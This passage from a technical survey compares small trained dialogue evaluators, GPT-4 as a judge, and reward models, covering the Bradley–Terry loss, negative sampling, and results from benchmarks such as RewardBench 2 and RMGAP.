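The small evaluator recognises more of the good replies, and GPT-4 identifies more of the misleading ones. However, the small evaluator was trained on replies from the same dataset. DEB had also already reached 92.7% on this kind of test in 2020.

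GPT-4 rarely accepts a bad reply. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, 97% of the replies it accepts are good, compared with 90% for the small evaluator, which counts against their conclusion that the small evaluator should decide when it accepts a reply. GPT-4's rejections are less reliable than the small evaluator's, at 83% correct against 92%. Under SLIDE's rule, GPT-4 has no influence once the small evaluator accepts a reply, even though it would probably catch most of the misleading replies that the small evaluator accepts. The rule also makes the final score jump. If $L$ is 0.1, raising $S$ from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the final score from 0.1 to 0.5.

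The combination's results are mixed. These are Pearson correlations on 600 rated replies per corpus:

| Corpus | Small evaluator | GPT-4 | SLIDE with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog++ | 0.728 | 0.709 | 0.773 |
| PersonaChat | 0.711 | 0.737 | 0.713 |
| TopicalChat | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.711 |

SLIDE helped only on DailyDialog++, where people wrote the replies. GPT-4 wrote the replies for the other two datasets, which may have given GPT-4 an advantage as a judge.

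### Reward models and rejected replies

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually need an evaluator called a reward model. People, or sometimes an AI model, compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its word-predicting output layer with one that produces a single number. The reward model computes a score from only the prompt and one reply, so it is reference-free.

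The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If $r_w$ is the preferred reply and $r_l$ the rejected one, the probability of that preference and the loss are

$$P(r_w \succ r_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(s(c,r_w) - s(c,r_l)\big) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(c,r_w) - s(c,r_l)\big)$$

Here the score $s$ can be any number. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for two replies to the same prompt give a probability of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and a loss of 0.37. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither result because this loss, like RUBER's triplet loss, depends only on the difference between the two scores.

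This loss would also work with random negatives. Suppose that one of two replies, $a$ and $b$, is the real next line and the other a random draw. The probability that $a$ is the real one is

$$\frac{p(a|c)\,q(b)}{p(a|c)\,q(b) + p(b|c)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a|c)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b|c)}{q(b)}\right)$$

The ideal score is then the pointwise mutual information between context and reply, plus a constant that depends only on the context. A classifier trained with random negatives learns the same quantity, so reward models differ from the earlier evaluators mainly in their data.

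The rejected replies in a reward model's training data are normally attempts to answer the prompt, whereas random negatives are usually off topic. If a person prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the reward model can learn from that choice, which random negatives don't offer. Preferences can also teach a model to favour polite, detailed or interesting replies.

A reward model learns little from easy comparisons. The gradient is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when $\Delta$ is 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that if all rejected replies are obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse preferences about format or refusals. Evaluators trained only on random negatives have much the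 same problem.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts from preference data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label records which reply won but not why, so if most winning replies are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail or politeness where they don't matter. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which concerns role-playing chatbots, adds that the standard loss treats slight and overwhelming preferences alike.

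### Negative sampling before human ratings

Negative sampling might still be useful as a first stage of training. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the FED ratings, training on 70% of the 375 replies and testing on the rest. An ordinary BERT model trained on the ratings reached a Spearman correlation of 0.240. A BERT model that had first had BCR training on DailyDialog reached 0.372 and needed three passes through the ratings instead of five.

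The work on the RoBERTa evaluator did not include this comparison. The result suggests that the first stage helps when ratings are scarce. BCR reached 0.286 on the whole FED set without human ratings, so training on about 260 ratings alone may have been less useful than training on unrated dialogue. But the test portion has only about 112 replies, and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.06 to 0.41 and 0.20 to 0.52, overlap widely.

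Yuan and colleagues hope the method will improve reward models, but they did not test it on preference pairs. Current reward models usually start from large language models, which are already good at predicting what comes next in a conversation, so reward models probably have less to gain from it than BERT.

### New prompts, new preferences and newer models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models and LLM judges on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the evaluator must pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than they did on the original RewardBench.

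| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B), reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLM judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, LLM judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The average includes a sixth part, on questions with several right answers. The on-topic part most resembles negative sampling, because its wrong replies answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model got nearly all of it right, while the much larger judges made more mistakes. Newer models have since replaced both judges. None of the six parts tests casual conversation.

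Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 replies on other tasks. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot, results dropped sharply if the reward model was built on a different base model from the chatbot's or had learned from different prompts, so the top-ranked model isn't always the best choice for training.

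Reward models do much worse when the best reply depends on what a particular user wants. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four replies to each question in different styles, then write a prompt to suit each reply. The prompts include requests for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and for an explanation suited to teenagers. The best of 24 evaluators picked the right reply 49% of the time when choosing among four, and 70% when choosing between two. The study covers style preferences stated in the prompt, so it may not predict how the models handle unstated preferences.

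*RMGAP* also shows how much the scoring method matters for an LLM judge. When Qwen2.5-7B rated each reply separately, it chose correctly between two replies in only 44% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because it often gave both replies the same rating, and ties count as errors. The Verifier scoring method raised the same model's accuracy to 67%.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how well trained judges work as chatbots improve. They trained LLM judges on maths problems and exam questions to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The older models answered 17% to 26% of the maths problems correctly, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers improved the results, so outdated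 training data must be part of the cause, though the newer pairs may also be harder for any judge. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

Fixed test sets can miss such failures. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for replies on which two reward models disagree most, and has a stronger judge decide which model is right. It reports systematic failures to generalise.

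### Where a small trained evaluator still has a case

The clearest advantage of trained evaluators is that they need less computing power. BCR's BERT model has 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Tulu-13B, and took two hours to train on a single graphics card. USR took six hours and GRADE took seven. Yuan and colleagues also list expense and running time among the drawbacks of LLM judges, but they measured neither.

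Training on negatives also avoids the need for human ratings. Yuan and colleagues had five people rate the replies to 600 contexts, each spending about two minutes per context. This took 100 hours and left about 500 usable items. At that rate, rating a set as large as DailyDialog would take over 2,600 hours. This is an advantage over reward models and other evaluators trained on human judgements, but not over LLM judges, which don't need new ratings either.

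A small trained evaluator is much faster than a language-model judge that writes out its reasoning, but not necessarily faster than a reward model. Reward models also compute a score in a single pass, and some have only 350 million parameters, fewer than GRADE.

A trained evaluator gives the same reply the same score every time. A hosted LLM's ratings can vary between runs, and averaging 20 ratings instead of using one raised G-Eval's mean correlation on the *GRADE* sets from 0.41 to 0.44. But developers can also get repeatable scores from an open LLM by reading the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", as Zhang and colleagues did.

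The evidence therefore supports using trained evaluators only for cheap, frequent checks of whether replies fit short, casual conversations like those in the training corpus. BCR matched GPT-4 on such conversations, but the comparison used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and replies from much older chatbots.
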